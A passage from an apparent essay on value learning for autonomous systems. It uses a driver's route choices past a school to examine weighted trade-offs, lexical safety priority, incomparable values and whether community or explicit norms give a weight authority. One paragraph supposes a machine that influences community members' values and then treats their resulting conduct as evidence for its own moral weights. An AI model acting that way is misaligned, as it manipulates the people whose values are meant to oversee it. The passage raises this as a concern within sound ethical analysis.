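The driver and the machine act differently once a breach would save more than 26 minutes, as in the four-hour flood. A machine can also pass that threshold on an ordinary day by adding up small savings. If it schedules 30 vans and one breach would save each of them a minute, the 30 minutes saved outweigh the penalty of 26.

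Suppose the driver's first priority is to minimise the expected number of injured children. The difference *d* between two routes can then be as small as one in a billion, and no finite weight fits every choice she could face. She would accept an hour's detour to reduce the chance of an injury from two in a billion to one in a billion. Hardly anyone drives like this, which is a good reason to doubt that people give safety strict priority over time. This behaviour is weaker evidence against absolute duties about deliberate acts, such as never killing on purpose, because drivers can keep such a duty on every trip.

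Other values may have no fixed order. Suppose two routes take equally long, one past the school and the other past a hospice whose patients need quiet. The driver thinks hard and can't say that either is better. If the routes were exactly equal to her, making the hospice route 2 minutes faster would make her prefer it, but it doesn't. A weighted sum can't represent this, because it gives each route a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. If she takes each route half the time, with or without the 2-minute difference, a maximum-entropy fit to her choices gives a beta near zero, as it would for a driver who chose carelessly.

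A range of weights describes her better, if the designer counts one route as better only when it is better under every weight in the range. Suppose the school route ranges from 5 minutes worse than the hospice route to 5 minutes better. Saving 2 minutes on either route then isn't enough to make it the better one, but saving 6 minutes is. More evidence can narrow a range that expresses the designer's ignorance of a single weight, but this range would be part of the driver's values and might never narrow. A careless driver with one fixed weight could just as easily have made the same trips, so the designer would have to ask her which explanation is right.

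### What would give a weight authority?

The argument for learning values from a community starts with the weaknesses of written rules. According to Arnold and colleagues, Russell and his co-authors proposed IRL partly because explicit rules seem too rigid to apply in many different settings. Norms also change. Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* describes research by Gillian Hadfield suggesting that groups keep revising their values through interaction, so values are not a fixed truth to embed in a machine. On this view, a system's moral weights have authority only while they match the community's current values.

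Keeping up with a community's values is complicated when the machine is part of the community. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues study systems of people and software in which members' values stop matching the governing norms as members join, leave and change their minds. They propose realigning the two by refining the norms and influencing members' values. A machine that did both could shape people's conduct and then use that conduct as evidence for its moral weights.

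Defenders of explicit norms prioritise accountability. Arnold and colleagues conclude that a system must represent legal, ethical and moral principles explicitly and use them in its decisions. Scheutz and Little add that such a system can cite the norm it followed, even when norms conflict. But someone has to write or approve the norms, and a list of norms alone doesn't determine which one should take priority when they conflict. Kasenberg and Scheutz's method resolves such conflicts using weights inferred from behaviour, so it combines explicit norms with learning from behaviour. Varys, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *HAVA*, also combine the two approaches. They treat norms as the means of achieving values such as safety and fairness, and use both norms and values to weigh an agent's reward.

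Whether it is right to use a weight depends partly on whose interests it affects, even if the fit is accurate and the rule is readable. A car can reasonably use the driver's own trade-off between comfort and minutes, because both are hers to give up. Her weight on the school street trades her minutes against a risk to children, who took no part in the demonstrations. If parents and the council could see the 10-minute figure, dispute it and change it, their agreement would be a better reason to use it than data from another thousand of her commutes.
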